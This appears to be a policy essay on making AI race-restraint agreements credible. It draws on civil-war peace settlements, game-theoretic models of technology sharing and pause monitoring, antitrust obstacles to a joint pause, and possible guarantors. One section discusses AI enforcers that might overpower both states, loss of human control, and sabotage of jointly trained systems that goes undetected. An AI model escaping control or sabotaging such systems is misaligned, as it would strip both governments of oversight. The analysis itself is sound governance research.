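Some evidence that such promises matter comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to radically transformative AI (AGI and other systems of comparable power). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) discusses 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort, openly or in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. If a team deploys a radically transformative system, another roll usually determines whether it is safe.

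The teams tended to divide into an American and a Chinese bloc. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

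The facilitators concluded that the best outcomes often required an agreement to protect the autonomy and values of states with opposing ideologies. Without one, the runner-up could see the leader's new system as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, became more accepting of a Chinese victory if such an agreement protected Western states.

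This is their judgement, not a count of games with and without such agreements. They designed the game, decided which actions succeeded and wrote the paper, and they filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Europe or North America, so the Chinese team usually showed how Westerners imagine China would behave. The games may also exaggerate cheating, because nobody can retaliate after the last turn, though in reality a decisive advantage could also prevent retaliation. At least 39 games included people with expert knowledge of AI or its governance, so the results are a reasonable guide to what such people fear, but much weaker evidence of what governments would do.

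The promise would also be hard to write down. A guarantee of sovereignty needs agreed borders, and China does not accept that Taiwan is a separate state. The leader might also dislike what the other side's systems would be free to do. A Chinese government that censors its own AI may not want its citizens to have access to uncensored American systems, and Washington could object to censored Chinese systems reaching Americans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the leader would have to build limits on its own behaviour into its systems and let the other side check them. That would require cooperation on the most sensitive national security technology, for which they see no precedent.

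### Why economic terms often disappoint

Caroline Hartzell calls economic power sharing "potentially potent" but "likely limited". It could move wealth from the capital to the regions, from one identity group to another, or to individual leaders. In the cases she examined, governments were reluctant to offer such terms, even though a share of the wealth looks easier to grant than a share of sovereignty. They were also often careless about carrying the terms out, and world markets and foreign institutions limited what the terms could change. Hartzell therefore expects such terms mostly to make individual leaders more powerful.

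Sierra Leone's Lomé agreement of July 1999 shows how badly sharing the gains can go. The rebels of the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) already held the main diamond fields. The agreement made their leader, Foday Sankoh, chairman of a commission in charge of the country's diamonds, gold and other strategic minerals, with the rank of vice-president. The commission was supposed to license mining and exports, with the proceeds going to schools, health care and war victims.

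The commission barely functioned, and the RUF kept smuggling diamonds, largely through Liberia. A UN panel estimated that diamonds earned the RUF between $25 million and $125 million a year. In May 2000 its fighters took about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage, and the war did not end until 2002.

The agreement failed partly because the West African troops who had held the RUF back were leaving and the UN force that replaced them was weak. The mineral terms also contributed, because Sankoh had little to gain from making the commission work. Legal diamonds would have paid for public services, while smuggled ones paid for his army. Negotiators for AI developers could make a similar mistake by letting the developer with the most chips decide who may buy more, or by paying a company's founders for a promise that its engineers and government have no reason to keep.

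### Sharing the profits

The best-known proposal for sharing profits from AI is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020. A company would commit in advance to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large relative to world output. Signing costs little today because no company earns that much. For example, if a clause took 20 percent of profits above 1 percent of world output, a company with profits equal to 3 percent of world output would give away 0.4 percent of world output and keep 2.6 percent.

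Such a clause could do a lot of good, but it would hardly slow a race, because the winner would still keep most of the money and a rival would receive only its share as part of humanity. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests wider ownership. Developers would remain companies under a government's oversight, but people, institutions and governments around the world could buy shares in them. A country that owned a tenth of every leading developer would receive a tenth of their shareholders' gains whoever won. Bostrom's plan could also start quickly because stock markets and company law already exist.

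Rivals could also hold shares in each other. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 1, and their owners first swap 30 percent of their shares. The winner's original owners would then get 0.7 and the loser's 0.3, so winning would be worth only 0.4 more than losing. If they swapped half their shares, both groups of owners would get the same financial return whoever won.

Small ownership stakes do much less to discourage a race. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, and the two companies kept releasing competing models. A share swap large enough to change the companies' incentives would probably raise problems under competition law, and their engineers and executives might still want to be first.

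Shares are also weak protection between hostile states. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. The Russian and Chinese governments are unlikely to have forgotten this, and a government with superintelligence would find it even easier to cancel a foreigner's shares. The bargain made before anyone knows who will win depends on the loser being able to collect its share.

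Access to computing power or models is more useful to a state that worries about its security, as long as the leader cannot switch it off. Chips in the laggard's own country are the safest form of access, but the laggard would also need such chips to restart a race, so the leader will be less willing to provide them.

### Sharing discoveries to prevent a race

A leader could instead share some of its discoveries in return for the laggard stopping its own research, a deal that Stafford and Trager (2022) model in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

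The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, whose stocks of knowledge differ by a gap G. In each period they first choose whether to do research, and whoever is ahead then chooses how much knowledge to share. The other parts of the model are:

- Research costs 1 per period and produces a discovery with probability ν.
- Each discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of being transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on the winner gets τ in every period and the loser pays κ.
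- Research can also cause an accident, which harms both states.
- A discovery that only the leader has is worth α to it per period. Once both have it, each gets α/2.

Under the deal, whenever the leader makes a new discovery it hands over one older one, so the gap stays at G. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing for good. The deal lasts only if, at the current gap,

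value of keeping the deal ≥ value of breaking it and racing

for both states.

The leader is tempted to withhold a discovery because it would then earn α from it instead of α/2. It has to weigh this gain against the risk that the laggard causes an accident or wins the race. The laggard has to decide whether free technology is worth giving up its chance of winning.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a researching state makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and a tenth of frontier discoveries are transformative. The example uses α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. The table adds the laggard's chance of winning an open race, which follows from the model's rules.

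| Gap | Laggard's chance in a race | Would the leader keep the deal? | Would the laggard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | No | Yes |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. A laggard very close to the leader would rather race, and one far behind has nothing to bargain with. The effect appears when ordinary advances are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out on its own. If they are worth a lot, there is a race however large the gap is.

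High stakes can make a deal easier. When κ falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader would not share at any gap, because it no longer fears losing enough, even though the laggard would always accept. A promise of sovereignty could therefore undermine a shared-technology deal. If the promise protected both sides, it would lower κ for both, and the leader might stop sharing, although losing the race that followed would be less frightening.

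The deal can survive even if one side cannot check on the other. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. But the leader already gives it technology for free, while it would have to pay for secret research, could not use the discoveries openly, and would be exposed by an accident. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if transformative AI is probably many periods away, or if accidents are likely or damaging. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader discovers, so the leader hands over one piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule. If the leader misses a delivery, the deal ends, even if the leader was unlucky and had nothing new to give.

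Stafford and Trager relax one side's monitoring at a time, so they do not show that the deal would hold if both states could cheat in secret. Their results also depend on transformative AI being fairly distant. If the shorter forecasts are right, secret research would be much more tempting.

### Whether sharing arms the rival

One objection is that sharing discoveries would help the laggard overtake the leader. Stafford and Trager answer that the laggard would learn just as fast on average by doing its own research, and that the leader never shares its latest discoveries. This holds in their model because both states are equally good at research. If the leader's AI systems made its research several times faster, a laggard working alone would fall behind, and the leader would give up part of its lead by sharing. The leader could share less, but then the laggard would have less reason to stop.

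The nuclear record supports both sides of the argument. Non-nuclear states, including American and Soviet allies, objected to the superpowers' first draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it offered them so little. The final 1968 version promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though about forty could build them. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of civilian nuclear help persuaded some states to join the treaty. But other studies found that states receiving this help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and to acquire them. One of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely, which suggests that help is safer when it comes with a binding commitment and inspections.

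Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear power. With new instructions, a model that writes good software can also help to attack computers or design a better model, whereas a reactor can't be turned into a bomb that way. The leader could begin by sharing techniques for securing data centres and preventing accidents, which would also make the leader safer. It could also share all its research up to a certain date, as Stafford and Trager suggest. The date would have to be recent, because Chinese developers are so close behind that they would gain little from year-old discoveries.

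Paying the laggard would avoid arming a rival, and in some versions of the model it works where sharing technology does not. But a laggard that takes money and stops its research falls further behind every year. Once it is too far behind to threaten a race, the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to race again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

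In the model, the laggard still has no protection once the leader reaches transformative AI, because neither side has any further moves. Many states that gave up the chance to build nuclear weapons could rely on a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend them, as well as on civilian technology. The United States and China have no stronger ally that could promise them the same.

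## Who could guarantee an agreement between AI developers

Walter's three conditions for a credible guarantor are its own interest in the peace, enough force to punish either side, and visible resolve. Companies in the same country already have a government that could meet these conditions. The United States and China have no government above them, so an outside guarantor of a deal between them would have to threaten a country much stronger than itself.

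### A government and its own companies

Two companies could sign a contract to limit their training runs, and a court could order a company that broke it to stop or pay damages. But lawsuits often take years, and a company on the verge of superintelligence might decide that breaking the contract was worth the damages. A licence would work sooner. If companies needed permission to train or use any model above a certain level, the government could refuse or withdraw it before a company gained much from cheating. Amodei proposed something similar in June 2026, asking for frontier models to be regulated like aviation, with mandatory technical testing.

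The American government is strong enough to guarantee an agreement between AI developers. In June 2026 it blocked Anthropic's Mythos model. It let companies and agencies use the model only after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, decided the safeguards were adequate, as Zimmermann reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (2026).

The US government's interest and resolve are harder to judge. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reports that the limits on the two companies met swift opposition. A government that wants its companies to beat China also has a reason to overlook cheating by whichever company is ahead, and a company about to pause will worry about that.

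Many people inside the companies would like the government to take on this role anyway. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked it to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same month that "we may have to pace" development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break the law.

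### How competition law obstructs a pause

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and agreements to restrict output are the standard example. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause the same way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

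Safety may not work as a defence under US antitrust law. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute, but nothing obliges its rivals to stop. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still delays another's product. A direct agreement between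 the companies carries the most legal risk. To trust it, they would want duties to notify each other, inspections and penalties for cheating. Competition law makes this commitment problem worse, because a plaintiff could use all of these terms to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed several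 weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs cite the talk of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Their bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI if they did so only to reduce certain security risks, including theft by hostile states, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself dangerously. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and prove their good faith if sued. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase the overall danger, for example by letting a less careful developer catch up.

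Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). But no exemption was law when the consumers sued in September, and antitrust experts were still debating the idea in mid-November. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of them opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the competition agencies. One pointed out that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that hurt competition. The agencies were already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026).

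The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). They share information to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026), but warning each other about a common threat is much easier to defend in court than promising not to build something.

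An antitrust exemption would let the companies make a deal, but it would not punish anyone who broke it. A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at certain capability thresholds would do more. Felstead points out that obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear, and the government would have to enforce the pause itself. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. Until it does, the government is strong enough to guarantee an agreement but has not committed to doing so, and the voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not change that.

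### States that supply the chips

No government can license both American and Chinese developers, but a few smaller states control supplies that both want. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan use these machines to make most of the world's best AI chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips use. These states could promise to stop supplying whichever side broke an agreement.

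To guarantee an agreement, chip suppliers would need to know where the chips go. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that sellers apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, with inspections afterwards and a ban on future shipments for anyone who cheats. The proposal is mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but suppliers could use the same records to enforce a deal between great powers.

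Cutting off a developer's supply of chips would punish cheating far too slowly if the developer needed only months to succeed. The chips it already owned would keep working, and it could continue to improve its algorithms. Suppose it expected to triple its stock of chips over the next year but got none. If its algorithms became three times as efficient in that year, it could still do three times as much as when the suppliers cut it off.

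The suppliers also have the most to withhold from the country that protects them. Taiwan relies on the United States to deter a Chinese invasion, and its chipmakers earn most of their money from American customers, so few in Beijing would expect it to cut off an American company. The suppliers have little left to withhold from China, because the Dutch government has long refused to license sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to it. If the United States stays ahead, the suppliers favour the stronger side, unlike Zimbabwe's guarantor, which favoured the side that was about to become weaker.

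They could be more useful if they delivered chips in small instalments, releasing each one only after an inspection found no violations. Many United Nations missions similarly tied benefits to compliance after civil wars. China would have a reason to accept such terms if it received chips it cannot buy now. But Washington would have to agree, because the machines contain American parts and Washington has used this to control their export.

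### Middle powers and an international agency

A larger coalition that included Japan, South Korea, Canada, most of Europe and perhaps India would have more leverage. Its members could close their markets to a company that broke the agreement, refuse to host its data centres and freeze its assets. They have at least as strong an interest in an agreement as any other candidate, because they would suffer if people lost control of a superintelligence and would be at the mercy of the United States or China if either won the race.

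Such sanctions would work better on companies than on governments, because a company that earns much of its revenue in Europe and Asia can't easily ignore them. A government could ignore them if it expected a decisive advantage within a year, since it could soon recover whatever it had lost. The coalition's resolve is also a problem, as Walter expected of coalitions in general, and most of its members depend on the United States for their defence. They could look more determined by announcing in advance how they would respond to each kind of violation, and by passing the necessary laws before anyone cheats.

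If developers put their models under split custody, a middle power could hold one of the keys. That would give it something concrete to withhold, and it could act within hours without sending troops. This arrangement depends on hardware that nobody has built yet.

An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have even less force of its own. The IAEA can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, which decides whether to punish it. The United States and China can each veto the Council's penalties, so neither would face one it opposed. A country can also withdraw from the agreement. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

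An AI agency could at most refuse to certify that a state is complying, so the states themselves would have to punish violations. The agency's reports could still matter a great deal, because a state is more likely to keep its side of the deal if someone it trusts will tell it when the other side cheats.

### The threat to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues think the rivals can already provide that punishment. If one state seemed close to a monopoly on superintelligence, the others would have reason to fear for their survival, whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They would disable the project before it was complete, and a state that expects this has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would not need a treaty as long as the states shared an understanding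 of the situation.

The standoff would need active management, according to the proposal. Each side should make clear in advance how its threats would escalate, from spying through covert and then open interference to physical attacks and wider hostilities. The proposal also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. The aim is to buy time for better verification, after which states could develop more capable AI without provoking an attack.

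Some illustrative numbers show how reliable the threat has to be. Suppose the current balance of power is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 3, and having its project disabled by rivals is worth 0.5. Leaving aside the risk of catastrophe, the state will hold back only if its rivals have at least an 80 percent chance of stopping it in time. Rivals that would notice 90 percent of projects and could stop 85 percent of those would have a 76.5 percent chance, which is slightly too low. If winning were worth only 1.5, a 50 percent chance would be enough.

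Detecting violations may be the hardest part. Large data centres are easy to see, but a developer could make a breakthrough in algorithms on chips that also serve ordinary customers. False alarms are dangerous too. Suppose that one in twenty suspicious facilities houses a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies identify 90 percent of these but also wrongly accuse 10 percent of the others. About two-thirds of their accusations would then be false, so a government that attacked every accused facility would mostly hit ones with no forbidden project.

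Escalation is the objection that worries people most, since both states have nuclear weapons. If a government considers defeat by a superintelligence as bad as a ruinous war, it should attack only when the rival's project is more likely to cause that defeat than the attack is to cause that war. Hardly anyone will be sure that a project is so dangerous early on, when it is easiest to stop, and by the time they are sure, it may be too late. The threat of attack is therefore a weak deterrent, because the government would probably not carry it out until too late, and the rival may notice this.

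A state could also try to protect its project by putting it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars. They add that rivals could interfere during construction or threaten something else the state values, and they suggest an agreement not to fortify, like the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences. The delay is a strong argument against building underground if superintelligence is only a few years away. The expense matters less, because the largest technology companies together already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. And if rivals can only deter a buried project by threatening other targets, they are again threatening a general war.

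In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race but still regard carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing, alongside cooperation. Deterrence and cooperation would probably work best together. An agreement with inspections would reduce false alarms and clarify what counts as a violation, while the threat of sabotage would let each side punish cheating without waiting for an outsider. The threat alone would not give the lagging side a share of the gains, and it would leave both governments guessing when the other will strike.

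### AI systems as enforcers

Some writers hope that AI systems will eventually enforce agreements between states, just as states let strangers rely on contracts by punishing whoever breaks them. The American states created an enforcer above themselves when they federated, but great powers have never trusted a world institution with enough force to restrain them. They might trust an AI system that controlled weapons and followed fixed rules, if they were confident that the rules would stay in place through every change of government.

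This could work only if the rivals' AI systems could build such a deal and the people in charge trusted them. The systems might fail to reach one if governments forbade them to bargain, or if neither side could find out enough about the other. As for trust, supporters of the idea expect leaders to rely on AI for much of their military and economy by then. Those leaders would only have to trust the enforcer enough to prefer it to the alternative, which might be a war or falling hopelessly behind within months.

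The two sides would have to verify any AI system that enforced their agreement. Researchers cannot tell how a model will behave just by inspecting its weights. If the rivals trained a new system together, one could sabotage it without the other noticing, and any tool for detecting sabotage would need checking too. Supporters of AI enforcement reply that very capable AI systems could inspect each other far more thoroughly than people can, and that states have signed useful treaties without being able to verify each other's intentions.

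That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a state that learns a treaty has failed can usually leave it and rearm. An enforcer strong enough to restrain both the United States and China could also overpower them, so a mistake in its design might be permanent. Such a mistake would expose both countries to the loss of control that gave them a reason to stop racing.

Supporters and critics also disagree about whether the rivals would wait that long. Faster AI progress makes promises harder to keep, but supporters expect the higher stakes to push governments to negotiate. Critics reply that a government may find it intolerable not to know whether it will win, and go to war sooner. They want a reason to believe that AI will improve coordination faster than it increases the danger of one side taking everything. Powell's model gives the critics some support. In the model, a larger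 prize raises the value of peace and the value of fighting in the same proportion, so it does not make a deal easier, though a more destructive war would.

Only the AI enforcer depends on technology that does not exist yet. States can already threaten to disable each other's projects, however dangerous that may be. A more modest option would be an unarmed AI that inspects data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could report only whether a facility complied, without revealing any secrets. This is speculative too, but if the inspector proved unreliable, the two sides could stop using it.

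### How the candidates compare

None of the outside candidates could guarantee a deal between the United States and China as Britain guaranteed Zimbabwe's settlement. In Walter's cases, weak guarantees worked only alongside strong internal terms, so the two states would have to provide much of their own protection and use outsiders mainly to detect cheating and raise the penalty for it.

| Candidate | What it could withhold or punish with | Interest | Strength | Visible resolve |
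|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government, over its own companies | Licences, fines, closure of data centres | Mixed, since it also wants them to beat foreign rivals | High, unless a company reaches superintelligence first | Uncertain |
| Chip-supplying states | New chips, machines and spare parts | Strong, but they profit from sales | Slow to take effect, with little left to withhold from China | Low towards the United States |
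| Coalition of middle powers | Markets, data centre sites, assets, perhaps a key to the models | Very strong | Fair against companies, low against the two great powers | Low unless members commit in advance |
| Agency like the IAEA | A clean report | Strong | None of its own | Inspectors are visible, but cannot punish |
| The rivals themselves, by threatening sabotage | The other side's AI project | Very strong | High against large, known sites | Doubtful, because an attack could start a war |
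| AI enforcer (does not exist yet) | Whatever force the states gave it | Depends on its design | Possibly too high | Nobody can test it yet |

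## The order, timing and verification of the transition

If the United States and China have to provide most of their own protection, a lot depends on what each gives up first. Governments and rebels have often settled who would get what and then failed during the transition. *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories* (Quinn and Sharif, 2022) reports that about three in four comprehensive peace agreements did keep the peace between the groups that signed them. When an agreement to end a war over the central government failed, fighting most often resumed within a year of the signing.

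### Angola and Mozambique

Angola's government and UNITA, Jonas Savimbi's rebel movement, signed peace agreements in 1991 and 1994 and went back to war after both. Mozambique's ruling party, Frelimo, signed a peace agreement with Renamo rebels in October 1992, after a war in which an estimated 900,000 people died. The agreement held for about twenty years.

| | Angola 1991 | Angola 1994 | Mozambique 1992 |
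|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission | About 350 unarmed military observers, plus police and election monitors | Up to 7,000 troops, slow to arrive | Between 6,000 and 7,000 troops at its peak |
| State of the armies | At the election, UNITA had demobilised about a quarter of its troops and the government less than half | No election took place, and UNITA kept much of its best force hidden | At the election, neither side had fully disarmed |
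| What the loser could expect | Very little | Ministries and seats in parliament | Seats in parliament, half of the new army, control of its home regions |
| Outcome | War within weeks of the vote | War again in December 1998 | No return to full-scale war, but smaller clashes from 2013 |

In Angola the two sides had kept to the political timetable, but demobilisation was far behind schedule when people voted in September 1992. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, still had an army, and losing the election would have left him with almost nothing else. Unfinished disarmament doesn't explain the return to war by itself, because Mozambicans also voted before the two sides had disarmed, and peace held there. Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, had much less to fear from losing.

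Walter (1997), in *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War*, points out that in Mozambique, Frelimo had granted Renamo's main demand, multiparty elections, by December 1990. The talks went on for almost two more years, mostly about guarantees. Renamo walked out in August 1991 because it thought Frelimo could rig the election, and one mediator spoke of its "deep fear of falling into the trap of integration". A year later Frelimo accepted outside enforcement. Within a month the two leaders had agreed that each side would supply 15,000 soldiers to a new army, and that Renamo could keep running the regions it held until the vote. Neither side began to demobilise until UN troops arrived.

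Frelimo won the presidency in October 1994 and refused to form a coalition. Renamo had won a majority in five of the ten provinces and refused to give up authority there, so Mozambique had two administrations. The agreement's foreign sponsors had not intended this, but it left Renamo with enough power to wait for the next election.

Other observers credit a military stalemate, a drought, mediation and the loss of foreign aid after the Cold War. Walter replies that all of these were present years before the two sides signed. These factors may still help explain why Renamo accepted defeat and UNITA didn't, since UNITA could fund another war by selling diamonds.

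The second Angolan agreement is harder to explain. Walter notes that after the 1992 disaster, UNITA refused to start demobilising until 12,000 UN peacekeepers were in place. It got fewer, but the mission was about as large as Mozambique's, and UNITA also got a share of the government. UNITA took up its ministries in 1997 and then put off handing over its last strongholds, which the government attacked the following year. An early benefit can persuade a frightened side to keep carrying out an agreement, but that side may also stop complying once it has the benefit.

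### What the parties promise and what they carry out

Many peace agreements include little detail on how fighters will disarm. Palik's *Costly Concessions* (2025) finds that only 78 of 292 agreements from 1975 to 2021 provide for all three parts of the process: collecting weapons, disbanding units and helping fighters into civilian life. Of those 78, 55 percent set up a national commission and 62 percent involve a third party. The 38 percent without a third party leave the former enemies to manage their own disarmament.

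Joshi and Quinn (2015), in *Implementing the Peace*, found that after comprehensive agreements signed since 1989, peace lasted longer when the parties carried out more of what they had signed. This was true both between the signatories and between the government and groups that had not signed. As with other studies of implementation, some of the link probably exists because peace makes an agreement easier to carry out. Chen, Lyu and Flint (2024), in *Mediating post-Civil War Peace*, found that peace was also more likely to last when mediators had helped both to write the agreement and to carry it out.

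The evidence on verification is less encouraging. One study, summarised on the website E-International Relations, found that temporary power sharing, procedures for settling disputes, and verification together raised implementation by more than 47 percent. But *Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace* (Mac Ginty, Joshi and Lee, 2019), which examined how long peace lasted after 34 agreements, found that peacekeeping helped and verification mechanisms did not. A likely reason is that a report of cheating only protects people if someone has the time and the means to respond.

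### Whether gradual steps are enough

These cases suggest that negotiators should have both sides move in small, matching stages, so that if one cheats, the other loses only what it gave up in that stage, not its whole army. No stage should leave either side unable to defend itself. They also suggest that a side should receive something valuable before it makes the concession it fears most, preferably in instalments that stop if the concession doesn't follow.

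Even a civil war settlement carried out in small steps ends with a single army, and Walter thinks this can undo the whole plan. Suppose the last of ten stages leaves the rebels defenceless. If they expect an attack afterwards, they will refuse to take that step. A government that foresees this has little reason to reward them for completing the ninth stage, and the same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier stage. Inspectors can't remove the fear because weapons are easy to hide. One rebel officer in Mozambique buried a cache of grenades during the talks in case they failed.

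AI developers may never have to take that tenth step. Walter contrasts civil wars with disputes in which the parties stay separate after a deal. American employers and unions settle 85 percent of their negotiations, compared with 47 percent for governments and rebels. That gap has many causes, but two developers under matched limits would also stay separate and keep their chips, staff and model weights. Walter's objection applies much more to a joint project, since its members would hand over most of what they need to start again.

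Even under matched limits, a developer could keep everything it owns and still lose the ability to respond if a rival's secret project needed less and less time to succeed.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how this could happen. In the model, a leader and a follower agree to stop developing more capable AI. The follower is six months behind. It normally advances partly through its own research but mostly by learning from the leader, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stands still while the follower carries on in secret, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. When its own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs is

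t = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ,

where G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader.

In practice a would grow, because the pause stops the two sides from developing models but not from building data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. The speed of the follower's research would therefore double with each year it waited before cheating. The visible gap between the two sides would stay the same throughout the pause, but a secret project would need 12 months to catch up if it began on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two.

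### When monitoring is worth its cost

As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to find a secret project in time. Let w be the number of months in which a response would still help, and m the rate at which inspectors would find a secret project, in findings per month. They find it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each side the following illustrative payoffs:

- C = 2.5 if both keep the agreement
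- X = 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time
- R = 1.0 if both race, which is also what a cheat gets if inspectors find the project in time
- 0.6 if it waits while the other side cheats

Each side also pays k for every unit of m. The agreement can work only if some level of monitoring is high enough to make cheating unprofitable and cheap enough for both sides to accept:

ln[(X − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/k.

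With these payoffs the left side is 0.383/w. Gan sets k at 27, so the right side is 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w, the follower's catch-up time, is at least 6.9 months, and it drops below that level 18.9 months into the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the two sides would rather race than pay for them.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can work |
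|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of the control after a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
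| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Cannot start |

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost instead of estimating them, so the dates are only illustrative. They still suggest that a five-year pause, like the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would need either much cheaper monitoring or other safeguards.

More closely matched rivals have less time. Raschka put Chinese models about three months behind American ones, half the lag in Gan's example. Under Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, an agreement could start with a three-month lag only if the follower had at most about a tenth of the leader's computing power. A follower that relied on the leader's discoveries would leave more time.

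Gan also sets a low standard for deterrence. At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of finding a secret project in time, so a government that cheated would succeed about two times in three. The rebels Walter describes would reject a plan that was 95 percent safe. Holding a cheating government's chance of success to 5 percent would require monitoring about eight times as intensive, with each unit of monitoring costing less than a quarter of what Gan assumes.

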